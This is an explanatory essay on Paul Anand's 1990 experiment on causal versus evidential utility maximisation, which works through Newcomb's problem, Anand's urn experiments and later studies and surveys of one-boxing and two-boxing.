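# Paul Anand's 1990 experiment on causal and evidential utility maximisation

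## What are the two types of utility that Anand set out to compare?

Decision theory is the study of choice when people are not certain what their acts will lead to. Its main tool is expected utility. To calculate an act's expected utility, you list the ways the world might be, judge how good the act's outcome would be in each, and take the average, weighted by probability. On the standard view, a rational person picks the act with the highest expected utility.

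This rule can be read in two ways. "How probable" can mean how probable a state of the world is given the news that you have done the act, or it can count only what the act would bring about. The two readings nearly always lead to the same choice. In 1990 the economist Paul Anand published "Two Types of Utility: An Experimental Investigation into the Prevalence of Causal and Evidential Utility Maximisation", a paper on how common each kind of reasoning is. The best-known case in which the two kinds lead to opposite choices is a puzzle about two boxes.

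### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the puzzle in 1960, and the Harvard philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. In the usual version, a transparent box holds $1,000 and an opaque box holds either $1 million or nothing. You can take only the opaque box, which philosophers call one-boxing, or take both, which they call two-boxing. A predictor has already forecast your choice, and put the million in the opaque box if it predicted you would take only that box, or left it empty if it predicted you would take both. Nozick added that the predictor also leaves the box empty if it expects you to decide by tossing a coin. The predictor has an excellent record, and you know all of this when you choose.

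| | Predictor foresaw one-boxing | Predictor foresaw two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Nozick drew two arguments from these four figures as a guest writer in Gardner's 1974 *Scientific American* column, *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*. The first is that taking both boxes pays $1,000 more whatever the predictor did, so two-boxing is better. Decision theorists call this dominance. The second is that a good predictor has almost certainly foreseen your choice, so you can expect $1 million from one-boxing and $1,000 from two-boxing. Nozick thought both arguments were powerful and that the difficulty was to explain what is wrong with one of them, a question on which people disagree.

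### The two formulas

Write A for an act, S for a state of the world, and u(A, S) for the utility of doing A when S is the case. The evidential expected utility of A is

V(A) = Σ P(S | A) × u(A, S)

where Σ tells you to add up the terms for all the states, and P(S | A) is the probability of S given that you do A. In words: imagine learning that you had done A, ask how likely each state would then seem, and use those likelihoods as weights. Richard Jeffrey built a general theory on this formula in *The Logic of Decision* (1965).

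The causal formula goes back to a letter that the philosopher Robert Stalnaker wrote in 1972, after coming across Nozick's puzzle. In it Stalnaker (1980), in *Letter to David Lewis*, proposed a different set of weights:

U(A) = Σ P(A > S) × u(A, S)

Here A > S stands for the conditional "if I were to do A, S would be the case". When your act has no influence on S, the probability of this conditional is the probability of S, which is the same for every act. For example, your act has no influence on whether the million is in the opaque box, because the predictor acted before you did.

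As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* recounts, Allan Gibbard and William Harper distinguished two types of expected utility in 1978. The first, which they called an act's value, or V, measures how welcome the news of the act would be. The second, which they called its utility, or U, measures how effectively the act brings about what you want. Evidential decision theory holds that a rational person maximises V, while causal decision theory holds that a rational person maximises U. Later versions of the formula for U replace its conditionals with states that specify the causal facts, but they give the same recommendation in Newcomb's problem.

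Decision theorists disagree about whether preferring something as news differs from preferring it as an act. In *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers*, Greene, Latham and colleagues (2024) quote Jeffrey, who denies the difference because a person deciding between two acts need not ask which he prefers as news and which as an act, "for he makes the news". They contrast this with the view of the causal decision theorist James Joyce that a two-boxer may sensibly wish to hear that she had taken one box and still be right to take both.

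Numbers make the gap plain. Let the predictor be right 90% of the time whichever choice you make, and let utility be proportional to money. Schmidtz and Wright (2008), in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, give the evidential sums:

V(one box) = 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000

V(two boxes) = 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000

One-boxing wins by $799,000, and it would win with a far worse predictor. Let r be the predictor's accuracy, again the same for both choices. One-boxing is then worth r × $1,000,000. Two-boxing brings in the certain $1,000 plus a chance of 1 − r at the million. So one-boxing has the higher evidential expected utility when

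r × 1,000,000 > (1 − r) × 1,000,000 + 1,000

which simplifies to 2r − 1 > 0.001, or r > 0.5005. A predictor barely better than a coin is enough. The figure depends on the payoffs, though. With $500,000 in the transparent box the threshold would be 0.75. It also depends on the assumption that utility rises in step with money, as Nozick pointed out to Gardner's readers. For someone to whom a million is worth only ten times as much as a thousand, the threshold is about 0.53.

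For the causal sums, let q be your probability that the million is already in the box. It takes the same value in both lines, because neither act can change what the predictor did:

U(one box) = q × $1,000,000

U(two boxes) = q × $1,001,000 + (1 − q) × $1,000 = q × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Two-boxing comes out exactly $1,000 ahead, whatever the value of q. That value may depend on what you expect yourself to do. A causal reasoner who is sure she will take both boxes should set q at 0.1, and she then compares $100,000 with $101,000. One who is sure he will take one box should set q at 0.9, and he then compares $900,000 with $901,000. Evidential reasoning instead compares $900,000 with $101,000, because it changes the probability of the million along with the act.

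Schmidtz and Wright credit the philosopher Isaac Levi with observing that "right 90% of the time" is naturally a claim about forecasts, whereas the evidential formula needs a claim about choices. Suppose the predictor forecasts one-boxing for 100 people and two-boxing for 900, and that 90% of each group do as forecast. Then 180 people take one box, and 90 of them find the million. Of the 820 who take both, 10 find it. The evidential expected utility is therefore $500,000 for one-boxing and about $13,200 for two-boxing, even though both kinds of forecast were 90% reliable. One-boxing still has the higher expected utility, but anyone who wants subjects to reason from the figure of 0.9 must tell them how often the predictor has been right about one-boxers and about two-boxers separately.

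### The case for each choice

The best short argument for one-boxing is about results. In his textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, Wolfgang Schwarz presents it roughly as follows. Of the people who faced the boxes before you, nearly all who took one left with a million, and most who took both left with a thousand. All you want is as much money as possible, and you can join whichever group you like. If practical reason is about reaching your goals in the light of what you believe, what more could it require?

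In one argument for two-boxing, from Nozick's 1969 essay, a friend knows what is in the opaque box and has agreed to signal which choice would leave you better off. She will signal "both" whether the box is empty or holds the million, because taking both boxes gets you an extra thousand either way. You therefore know her advice before she gives it. The argument is hard to refute because it does not depend on any view about probability. It assumes only that you should do what someone with your interests and more information would certainly tell you to do.

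Two-boxers expect to find the box empty, not to outwit the predictor. Stalnaker notes that after taking both boxes, it would be rational to bet that you have missed the million. But two-boxers deny that one-boxers' riches are a reason to imitate them. Schwarz compares one-boxers to people who fly business class, who are richer on average than those who fly economy, although buying the ticket will not make you rich. The one-boxers with a million were lucky that the predictor had, in effect, given them a choice between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000.

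Nozick had a parallel case meant to show where evidential reasoning goes wrong. A man does not know which of two men is his father. One of them died young of an inherited disease, and the gene for it also inclines people towards scholarship. The man would somewhat prefer academic life to professional baseball, but he chooses baseball because becoming an academic would be a sign that he has the gene. In Gardner's column, Nozick called this reasoning "perfectly wild", since nobody can choose his father. But he also warned against relying too much on the parallel. Whatever makes the disease case clear and Newcomb's problem puzzling might also be a reason to decide them differently, and anyone who offers the parallel has to rule that out.

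One-boxers can reply with the argument in *Two-boxing is irrational*, which asks what a person who already expects to take both boxes could be aiming at. She cannot be aiming at the million, because she believes it is not there. She can say only that she will get more than she would by taking one box, and the paper denies that this is an intelligible aim. A causal decision theorist will answer that it is a perfectly good aim, since choosing well means doing better than you otherwise would. This is probably the most basic disagreement between the two sides. They want the same money and accept the same facts about the predictor, but they differ over which comparison a chooser should make.

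Causal and evidential decision theorists disagree about what to do in Newcomb's problem once the forecast has been made, but they can agree about how to prepare for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that a causal decision theorist can hold that anyone who foresees the problem should train herself to be the sort of person who takes one box, since that training would influence the forecast.

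### Why ordinary choices do not separate them

Very few decisions look like this. In an example from Schwarz, a student wonders whether to study for an exam. She is 90% confident of passing if she studies and 20% confident if she does not. With utilities of 1 for passing after study, −8 for failing after study, 5 for passing without it and −2 for failing without it, studying has an evidential expected utility of 0.1 and not studying −0.6. The causal expected utilities are the same, provided that the gap between 90% and 20% reflects the effect of studying on her chances. In that case, her choice to study does not show which kind of utility she maximises.

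In general, P(S | A) and P(A > S) are equal, and so are V and U, when an act is evidence for a good outcome because it helps to cause it, or when it is neither evidence for the outcome nor a cause of it. David Lewis, himself a causal decision theorist, granted that the noncausal theory gives the right advice when causal relations are suitable, "as they very often are" (Lewis (1988), in *Causal decision theory*). For maximising V and maximising U to lead to different choices, an act must be good evidence for something you want, have no influence on it, and have some drawback. The evidence must also be strong enough to outweigh the drawback in the evidential sum.

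Real-life cases that seem to separate causal from evidential utility often turn out not to. Suppose you believed, as tobacco companies once suggested, that smoking is harmless and that a gene causes both the desire to smoke and cancer. Smoking would then be a sign that you have the gene, but it would do no harm. With Schwarz's illustrative numbers, the evidential expected utility is −7 for smoking and −2 for abstaining, while the causal expected utility is higher for smoking. Defenders of evidential decision theory reply that a person who feels the desire already has the evidence of the gene. Smoking adds nothing to that evidence, so its evidential utility is higher too. Philosophers call this the tickle defence. If it works, the smoking case cannot distinguish the two kinds of reasoner. Newcomb's problem is meant to avoid this objection, because the predictor's forecast tracks the choice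 itself, whatever you felt beforehand.

A prisoner's dilemma between two people who think alike is less fanciful than Newcomb's problem. Each suspect can confess or stay silent, and confessing shortens your own sentence whatever your partner does. Suppose each serves five years if both confess and one year if neither does, while a lone confessor goes free and the silent partner serves eight. If you are 80% confident that your partner will do as you do, your evidential expected sentence is 2.4 years if you stay silent and 4 if you confess. Confessing still has the higher causal expected utility. An experimenter could use this dilemma, but a subject who stays silent may be acting out of loyalty or may think confessing is shabby. Newcomb's problem removes these motives by replacing the partner with an opaque box, which also makes it strange. An experiment to distinguish the two kinds of utility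 has to use Newcomb's problem or something nearly as contrived.

### How people reason and how they should

The arguments so far for and against the two choices concern the normative question of what a rational person ought to do. The descriptive question is what people actually do, and why. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* (2017) distinguishes the choices people are disposed to make from those they ought to be disposed to make.

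How people choose and how they should choose are separate questions. If nine people in ten took one box in Newcomb's problem, causal decision theorists could still say that those people were mistaken, just as the gambler's fallacy is a mistake however many people make it. Likewise, the argument from the informed friend could be sound even if no one outside academic philosophy has ever reasoned that way.

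Anand's title, with the words "prevalence" and "maximisation", poses a descriptive question about how common a behaviour is, not whether people should engage in it. Greene and colleagues asked much the same question in 2024, when they set out to find whether people's implicit decision theory is closer to the causal or the evidential kind. For this question, the informed friend and the business-class passengers matter only as thoughts that a subject may or may not have.

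## What is known of Anand's experiment and its results?

Anand's paper appeared in the *Greek Economic Review*, but no readily available source reports how he ran the experiment or how many subjects chose each option. The library catalogue EconBiz lists the paper without an abstract. Neither RePEc's index of his economics writing, *Paul Anand*, nor his Open University staff profile, *Prf Paul Anand*, lists it.

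We can infer from the title that Anand ran an experiment and treated causal and evidential utility as two types of utility. His wording is close to that of Gibbard and Harper's 1978 paper, "Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility", so he was probably working with their distinction between U and V. But the title does not mention Newcomb's problem. Anand may have used the two boxes, a prisoner's dilemma between people who think alike, or some other story in which U and V favour different choices. Nor can we tell from the word "prevalence" which type he found to be more prevalent.

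Later researchers could easily have missed Anand's paper. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* omits it from both its review of earlier experiments and its list of references. The review covers only the letters of Gardner's readers in 1974, a small controlled study of 1979, and Shafir and Tversky's study of 1992. The omission is not evidence that Anand's study was poor, but the review's finding of a majority of one-boxers in all the earlier data is based on only those three sets of answers, and Anand's results may or may not agree with them.

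Anand's book *Foundations of Rational Choice Under Risk* (1993) is the obvious place to look for a fuller account. According to the Open University profile, it brings together much of his earlier work, but the profile does not state whether the book includes this experiment.

### Anand's doubts about expected utility

Much more is known about the research surrounding the paper. Anand's 1986 Oxford doctoral thesis was titled *Axiomatic Choice Theory*, and in 1987 he published an article on whether the axioms of preference are "really rational". These axioms are rules of consistency. Transitivity, for example, requires that if you prefer A to B and B to C, you also prefer A to C. In 1993 Anand published an article on the philosophy of preferences that break this rule.

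The axioms matter because of an argument the statistician Leonard Savage made in 1954. If a person's preferences obey certain axioms, an observer can describe that person as maximising expected utility and work out the probabilities from the person's choices, without assuming that people think in numbers. If the preferences break the axioms, there may be no set of probabilities that fits them.

Anand (1990), in *Analysis of Uncertainty as Opposed to Risk*, pointed out that people often break the axioms. Savage's answer was that the axioms are rules for rational choice, so someone who breaks them has made a mistake. Anand counted himself among the researchers who also doubted this.

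His main example came from Daniel Ellsberg, who in 1961 described a choice between two urns of red and black balls. The proportions in the first urn are unknown, and the second is half red and half black. Asked which colour they would rather bet on, people commonly have no preference in either urn, so by Savage's method they must think red and black equally likely in both. Yet Ellsberg reported that people would rather bet on red from the second urn than on red from the first, and likewise for black. These preferences imply that red and black each have a probability below 0.5 in the first urn, which is impossible because every ball is one colour or the other and the two probabilities must add up to 1.

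Ellsberg concluded that people dislike vagueness, and that this dislike is not a belief about the colour of the balls. Anand called the vagueness "uncertainty", to distinguish it from "risk", where exact probabilities exist, and he thought that models of choice should account for it separately. He gave the example of a farmer whose investment depends on next year's interest rates. The farmer may be sure that an extortionate rate is less likely than 15%, but still have little idea whether rates will go up or down, which is what he needs to know.

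Both formulas for expected utility need definite probabilities. As the formulas stand, someone who avoids the first urn because it is vague is therefore maximising neither V nor U. Some people may thus be neither of the two kinds of maximiser in Anand's title.

### The urn experiment

*Analysis of Uncertainty as Opposed to Risk*, published in *Agricultural Economics*, reports several experiments with students. It is a separate study from the one in the *Greek Economic Review* and does not deal with Newcomb's problem. It shows how Anand conducted experiments at around the same time, but readers cannot infer the other study's samples, questions or payments from it.

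Anand designed the first of these experiments to answer Harry Roberts, who had criticised Ellsberg's work in 1963. Roberts suspected that some of Ellsberg's subjects had no preference but felt obliged to state one, and that others had misunderstood the odds. In either case, we could learn little from their choices about their attitude to uncertainty. Anand observed that none of the later experiments had dealt with these objections.

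Anand asked 30 volunteers at Oxford to imagine three containers, each with ten balls. The marked container held five black balls and five white. Of the two unmarked containers, one held seven black and three white, and the other held three black and seven white. He asked the volunteers whether they would rather draw from the marked container or an unmarked one, why, and how probable a black ball was if they drew from an unmarked one. He left a blank space for the first answer instead of offering two options, so that anyone who had no preference could say so.

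Since you cannot tell the unmarked containers apart, the probability of drawing a black ball from one of them is ½ × 0.7 + ½ × 0.3 = 0.5. The probability is the same for the marked container, so expected utility gives no reason to prefer either.

Nineteen people chose the marked container and eight an unmarked one. Two declared themselves indifferent, and one answer was unusable. Anand reported that the lean towards the marked container was significant at the 5% level, though it is a close thing: an exact two-sided test on 19 against 8 gives a figure just above 5%. He then sorted the reasons that people gave:

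| Reason for the choice | Responses |
|---|---|
| Avoiding uncertainty | 12 |
| Preferring uncertainty | 4 |
| Indifference | 7 |
| Instinct | 2 |
| Don't know | 4 |
| Misread the question | 4 |

The total is 33, so he must have put some people's answers under more than one heading.

Roberts was partly right. Seven responses gave indifference as the reason, although only two people had declared indifference when they chose. Several people had evidently named a container without preferring it, even though they could have declared their indifference in a blank space. The results gave stronger support to Roberts's worry about whether people understood the problem. Only 21 of the 30 gave the correct probability, while five gave a wrong one and four gave none. Anand considered the problem trivial, but he did not attribute the errors to laziness, because some of the people who failed had left extensive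 rough workings on their forms.

That left 16 people whose choice matched a reason to do with uncertainty and did not rest on a misunderstanding of the odds. From choices alone, Anand would have counted 27 people who seemed to like or dislike uncertainty. Two extra questions removed 11 of them. Ellsberg's effect still appeared among the remaining 16, by 12 to 4, but it was much less widespread than the choices had suggested. Counting one-boxers and two-boxers without asking for their reasons carries a similar risk.

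The method has weaknesses. Anand sorted the reasons himself, and he conceded that it was hard to be sure which apparent misreadings were genuine, though he saw little room for dispute over the answers about uncertainty. The subjects also gave their reasons after choosing, so some of these reasons may have been afterthoughts.

### Changing the story

Anand also tested whether people choose differently when the same kind of problem has a more realistic setting. He asked students at Oxford and Göttingen to imagine that a company was offering them a free fertiliser additive, worth £100 or 400 Deutschmarks to them if it worked. One brand had a 50% chance of working and the other "a 30-70% chance". Of 267 students, 151 (56.5%) chose the brand with the definite chance, compared with 70.4% of those who had expressed a preference between the containers. Anand found that the difference was not statistically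 significant, although it was in the same direction in both countries.

However, the fertiliser question differs from the urn question in more than its realism. The contents of the containers fix the probability of a black ball at 0.5, but "a 30-70% chance" gives only a range. A student who suspected that the true figure was nearer 70% would have had a good reason to choose the second brand. This difference, rather than the realism, could explain some of the change in answers between the two questions.

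Anand got a clearer result from a simpler question. He asked students whether they would call heads or tails in an imaginary coin toss, with a prize for a correct guess. Among those who picked a side, 32 of 48 at Oxford and 132 of 211 at Göttingen picked heads, a bias far too large to put down to chance. Anand had predicted the bias, and he expected it to be weaker in Germany because tails have bad associations in English, such as with the devil, whereas the German word for that side of the coin means "number". The German figure was slightly lower, but the difference was not significant. Expected utility gives no reason to prefer either side of a fair coin, so these students were responding to something that neither V nor U takes into account.

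In a third experiment, Anand asked the Göttingen students how much they would pay for a draw that would win them 400 Deutschmarks if the ball was black, and received 218 usable answers. Some versions offered a 50% chance of winning. Others also let the student draw from unmarked urns with a combined chance of 60%, so expected utility theory predicts that students would pay more for these versions. The prices did not differ significantly. Anand suggested that people may have avoided the unmarked urns despite the better odds, so the extra option did not make the offer worth more to them.

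But his data can hardly support that explanation. The average price was 41 Deutschmarks, with a standard deviation of 64. If prices rose in proportion to the chance of winning, the better odds would have added about 8 Deutschmarks, but the standard error of the comparison is about 9. Even if the students had behaved exactly as expected utility predicts, Anand would probably have found no significant difference.

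### Students and imaginary money

In 1990 economists still had to justify running experiments. Textbooks described economics as a non-experimental subject, and the game theorist Ken Binmore had mocked experiments that look for facts without a theory to test, calling them "fishing expeditions". Anand replied that such experiments make sense when theory makes no prediction, makes several, or is known to be wrong.

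Anand took his examples from game theory. In Battle of the Sexes, nobody can predict what the players will do from the payoffs alone. In the prisoner's dilemma, theory predicts that both players will confess, but in experiments many people don't, even when they play only once. This is as close as the agricultural paper comes to Newcomb's problem. Anand used the dilemma only to show that theory cannot replace observation, and did not ask whether the people who don't confess are reasoning evidentially.

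He defended the use of students on narrower grounds, arguing that agriculture students are reasonably representative of the people who go into farm management and that many of them have already learned how farmers make decisions. Conclusions about farmers drawn from them may therefore be safer than conclusions about human thinking in general drawn from psychology graduate students. The argument is sensible, but it works only where the students resemble a population that the researcher wants to know about. It would not help much with the question in the title of Anand's other paper, which concerns prevalence. Prevalence is always relative to a population, and students cannot represent a profession of people who choose between Newcomb's boxes, because none exists.

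The stakes were imaginary for nearly everyone except five economics students at York, who each received £1.50 and priced 31 gambles whose odds varied in vagueness. Anand then drew two of the gambles at random and gave each student the one they had priced higher, which gave them a reason to rank the gambles by their real preferences. One student took out a calculator almost at once, and another copied him but gave up a few minutes later, complaining that "it didn't help". Only one of the five preferred the vaguer odds.

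Anand thought payment was neither sufficient nor necessary for careful answers, since subjects may misunderstand the scheme and people often make an effort without being paid. He cited a study by Grisley and Kellogg of farmers in northern Thailand. Its payments gave a cautious farmer a reason to report that all kinds of weather were equally likely, but the farmers seem to have co-operated anyway. If so, badly designed payments need not ruin an experiment. This would not show that people choose the same way for imaginary money as for real money, and Anand acknowledged that his paper assumed unpaid answers could indicate what happens outside the laboratory. He did not give the York students' questions to an unpaid group, so his results do not test that assumption.

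## What have other experiments and surveys found?

Nozick took the first informal poll, among friends and students. In his 1969 essay, as quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Newcomb's Problem*, he reported that nearly everyone found the right choice obvious but that they "seem to divide almost evenly" over which it was. Later studies have found shares of one-boxers ranging from under a third to nearly nine in ten.

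### Before 1990

Gardner presented the problem to readers of *Scientific American* in July 1973, and they wrote in with their answers. Of the first 148 letters described in his follow-up column, 89 favoured one box and 37 favoured both. The other 22 rejected the choice: five writers proposed ways to cheat, 13 thought the conditions impossible or inconsistent, and four argued that the predictor could not exist. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* reports a final count of 483 for one box out of 652, or 74%. It treats everyone else as a two-boxer, so the count presumably leaves out letters like those 22.

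The letter-writers were not a random sample, and they had read an argument for each side before they answered. But they also gave reasons, which a count of choices would miss. Many of the one-boxers had worked out the threshold of 0.5005 and saw no puzzle. Others would try to settle on one box, but only if the predictor had not yet made its forecast when they began to think, which is how a causal reasoner should answer. Isaac Asimov wanted to take both boxes to express his free will, though he expected to lose the million by doing so. If money is all that counts, his reason has nothing to do with either causal or evidential expected utility.

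Kenneth MacCrimmon and Stig Larsson ran the first controlled study in 1979, and 17 of their 19 participants took one box. With so few people, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 67% to 99%. It is also unclear whether the participants understood that their choice did not affect the prediction. Anyone who thought it did had a causal reason to take one box.

George Quattrone and Amos Tversky looked for evidential reasoning without using boxes. *Avoiding greedy behavior in situations of uncertainty* (Arad, 2014) briefly describes their 1984 experiment, in which people took a medical test where some behaviours were signs of good health, such as a strong heart. Participants tended to behave in ways that would earn them a good diagnosis, although this could not make their hearts stronger. Nozick's would-be scholar does much the same when he takes up baseball to avoid a sign of the fatal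 gene. The experiment suggests that reasoning Nozick called wild may be fairly ordinary, although participants who wanted to look healthy to the experimenter might have behaved the same way.

### Shafir and Tversky's computer program

Two years after Anand's paper, Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky tried to make the predictor less mysterious. They told 40 participants that a computer program had predicted their choices from a database. The program was fictitious. One box held 20 points, and the other held either 250 points or nothing. According to Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, participants read that the program had correctly predicted the choices of 92% of the people who took one box and 83% of those who took both.

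The calculation that gave an accuracy threshold of 0.5005 for the original boxes gives 0.54 for these payoffs. The stated figures are far above that. They also give the accuracy for each choice separately, as the evidential formula requires, so we can put them straight in:

V(one box) = 0.92 × 250 = 230 points

V(two boxes) = 20 + 0.17 × 250 = 62.5 points

Taking both boxes still has the higher causal expected utility, by 20 points. Twenty-six of the 40 participants (65%) took one box. This is fairly weak evidence of a majority, since an exact two-sided test against an even split gives a p-value of about 0.08.

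Shafir and Tversky held that without backward causation there are no grounds for taking one box. Most people took one box anyway, which *Thinking through uncertainty* (1992) attributes to quasi-magical thinking. A gambler who throws a die harder to get a high number, and believes that this works, is thinking magically. Someone who thinks quasi-magically acts as if her choice could affect what is already in the box, but doesn't believe that it can. Shafir and Tversky connected this with the prisoner's dilemma, in which their subjects cooperated more often when they did not know the opponent's response.

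They assume that only causal reasoning could justify a choice. An evidential decision theorist would reply that the participants had an excellent reason to take one box, because 230 is more than 62.5. The 26 choices are consistent with both interpretations.

However, people sometimes turn down free money even when there is no predictor. Arad asked 49 people at University College London to choose an amount between £16 and £23, write it on a sticker and put it on one face of a die. If that face came up, they won the amount they had written. The chance of winning was one in six whatever they wrote, but 31% chose less than £23. Arad suggested that some had a gut feeling that greed would bring bad luck. When she described the result to 35 other students, 46% gave an explanation of this kind. Some of the rest thought that the participants had misunderstood the task or had not wanted to look greedy.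 Choosing a smaller amount was not evidence of winning, so nobody gave up the larger prize for that reason.

### Philosophers and the public

In November 2009 PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy, surveyed philosophers on questions including Newcomb's problem. Among 931 faculty members, 31.4% accepted or leaned towards two boxes and 21.3% towards one, while nearly half gave some other answer. Specialists in decision theory were more decided. *Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?* reports that 19 of the 31 chose two boxes, eight chose one and four gave another answer. Among philosophy undergraduates, 40 chose one box, 35 chose two and 142 picked neither.

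Studying decision theory may turn people into two-boxers, but the survey compared different people at different stages, so people inclined to take both boxes may also be more likely to become decision theorists. Learning about the problem evidently does not push everyone in the same direction. The same post reports a 2012 survey of Less Wrong, an online forum about rationality, in which 726 people chose one box and 78 chose both. Its readers had also seen plenty of arguments, but nearly all the forum's posts on decision theory either argued for one-boxing or assumed it.

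When PhilPapers repeated its survey in 2020, 39% of 1,071 philosophers chose two boxes and 31% chose one. Among 48 decision theorists, 73% chose two boxes, up from 61% in the earlier survey, and 21% chose one (*2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*). The increase may not mean that specialists changed their minds, because both groups were small, and the second survey covered a wider range of departments and let people choose more than one answer.

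The largest poll took place in the *Guardian* in 2016, after Alex Bellos set the problem in his puzzle column. Johnson (2025) reports in *Newcomb's Paradox* that 53.5% of the 31,854 votes were for one box and 46.5% for both. With so many votes, there is almost no random error, but people who read a puzzle column and choose to vote may not represent people in general. *A survey of polls on Newcomb's problem* describes a wider collection of polls by Caspar Oesterheld and Johannes Treutlein, who found that philosophers tend to prefer two boxes and most other groups one.

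### The same story, with opposite majorities

Preston Greene, Andrew Latham, Kristie Miller and Michael Nielsen published *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* in the journal *Synthese* in 2024. They wanted to rule out backward causation more firmly than earlier researchers had, and to check that people understood the problem.

Their vignette replaces the boxes with a game show in which the host offers you $1,000. Before the show, a machine predicted whether you would take it. If the machine predicted that you would refuse, $1 million is already in your bank account; otherwise, you get no such deposit. The machine has made two million predictions without a mistake. Refusing the $1,000 corresponds to one-boxing, and taking it to two-boxing.

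In the first experiment, 84 of 99 people (84.8%) were one-boxers, meaning they refused the $1,000. In the second, only 31 of 92 (33.7%) did. The gap is far too large to be due to chance, and Greene and colleagues name three differences between the experiments that might explain it.

The second vignette had one extra sentence, explaining that the machine collects information about you before you arrive and uses it to predict what you will do. It was also followed by four comprehension questions instead of two. The original two asked what you would receive if the machine had predicted your choice correctly. The set of four also covered the cases in which it was wrong, so people had to notice that they could take the $1,000 and have the million too. The researchers recruited the first group through Amazon Mechanical Turk and the second through Prolific, both of which pay people to do tasks online.

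Greene and colleagues think the questions probably mattered more than the sentence, since Shafir and Tversky had also described how their program worked and still found that most participants one-boxed. They suggest that people tacitly treat a very strong correlation as causal. Thinking about the machine's possible mistakes, they think, breaks that habit by making it clear that the money is either in the account or not, whatever you do now.

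This is plausible, but the comparison with Shafir and Tversky is a weak reason to discount the extra sentence. Their participants read a different story, with different payoffs and a less accurate predictor, and there were only 40 of them. The wording of the four questions is also slightly uncertain, because the preprint prints one of them twice and has none about taking the $1,000 when the machine predicted that you would. This is probably a slip, since Greene and colleagues describe the questions as presenting all four outcomes.

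The researchers also used the comprehension questions to decide whose answers to count. They excluded 244 of 343 people from the first experiment and 228 of 320 from the second, about 71% each time. Some had failed attention checks or had not followed instructions. Others had wrongly answered a question about the game show or about an unrelated story that everyone also read. The harder test in the second experiment may have removed people who could not imagine the machine being wrong, most of whom would have taken one box, without changing anyone's mind.

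Exclusions are unlikely to account for the whole gap. The extra questions would have had to remove about 76 of the first experiment's 84 one-boxers and none of its 15 two-boxers to produce a group with 66% two-boxers. That would have left only 23 of the original 343 people, an exclusion rate of 93%, but the second experiment excluded no larger a share than the first, even though its test was harder. The people on Prolific may therefore have been more careful, and more careful people may choose differently. The choices of the people excluded would help to settle this, but the paper does not report them.

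Greene and colleagues also measured news preferences by asking people to imagine waking after a hard night out, unable to remember what they had decided, and to say which choice they would prefer to learn they had made. A two-boxer who reasons as Joyce does should hope to learn that she refused the $1,000, because then she is almost certainly rich. Few two-boxers did. In the second experiment, 56 of the 61 two-boxers preferred to learn that they had two-boxed, and 30 of the 31 one-boxers preferred to learn that they had one-boxed. In the first, six of the 15 two-boxers gave the answer Joyce would expect, but that is too few people to support a conclusion.

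The researchers concluded that two-boxers outside philosophy generally do not distinguish between what they would choose and what they would like to hear. However, the question came straight after the choice, so some people may have taken it as an invitation to stand by their decision.

The unrelated story, about a pill, tested for future bias, which is the preference for pains to be in the past and pleasures in the future. Two-boxers dismiss the prediction because it has already been made, so Greene and colleagues expected them to be more future-biased than one-boxers. They found no sign of this. In the second experiment, 23 of the 61 two-boxers were future-biased, compared with 13 of the 31 one-boxers.

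### Real money and a pretend predictor

Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, paid people according to what they chose. One box always held $1, and the other held $3 or nothing. They told participants that an AI system had already predicted their choice and that nothing they did could change the contents, but no system had made a prediction. In the first study, the "prediction" was always that the person would take one box, so everyone got the $3, and those who took both boxes got $4 in total.

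Unlike the earlier experiments, this one had a comparison group. Naito and Shirado randomly assigned some participants to a version in which a picker wheel or random generator filled the box without a prediction. These participants had no evidential reason to give up the dollar, but 26 of 100 did so in the first study and 15.3% of 300 in the second. With the AI predictor, 41 of 100 gave it up in the first study. In the second, 45.0% did, and the share was not significantly different (42.0%) among people who had first chatted with a program that asked about their attitudes to risk and luck.

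Mentioning a predictor raised one-boxing by 15 percentage points in one study and by nearly 30 in the other. The rest of the one-boxing had some other cause. Naito and Shirado's participants had all passed a comprehension check, so we can't simply attribute it to misunderstanding the rules. Shafir and Tversky made no such comparison, so we can't tell how many of their 26 one-boxers would have left the 20 points behind even without a predictor.

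Even the one-boxing that the predictor did cause is hard to explain as evidential maximisation. With these payoffs, and equal accuracy for both choices, one-boxing has the higher evidential expected utility only if the predictor is right more than two thirds of the time. Naito and Shirado did not state an accuracy, but they asked people in the second study how often the AI would predict the choice they had just made, and the average answer was about 62%. At that accuracy, taking one box has an expected value of $1.86 and taking both has an expected value of $2.14, so evidential reasoning also favours taking both.

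In both AI groups, one-boxers and two-boxers gave similar estimates, with no significant difference between them, so the average does not seem to hide a group of one-boxers who were much more confident in the AI. Naito and Shirado therefore suggest that one-boxing also depends on a second belief, that you will do what you now expect yourself to do. A statistical model that mixed causal and evidential reasoning fitted the choices slightly better than a purely evidential one, and both did better than a purely causal one. However, Naito and Shirado did not measure the second belief directly but estimated it from the choices it was meant to explain.

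Some participants' explanations fit neither causal nor evidential reasoning. One person expected the AI to predict a careful choice and took one box to do the opposite. If that guess was right, the box was empty and the person got nothing.

In a third study, 303 people read everyday stories with no money at stake. In one, a company has already decided whether to offer you a job, based on a prediction of whether you will go to interviews elsewhere, and you must decide whether to accept another interview. Across three such stories, 26.7% of answers matched one-boxing when an AI made the prediction and 36.6% when human experts did, compared with 10.6% when there was no prediction. One participant showed the causal misunderstanding that Greene and colleagues suspected, turning down the interview so as not to "jeopardize" the offer despite having been told that the company's decision was final.

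The fourth study had 201 people play five rounds for money. For half of them, the AI always predicted two-boxing, and their rate of one-boxing fell to 30.6% by the last round. For the others, it always predicted one-boxing, and their rate stayed about the same. Repeated play complicates the problem, because someone who thinks the AI learns from each round has a causal reason to take one box early on.

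### Which differences have a known cause?

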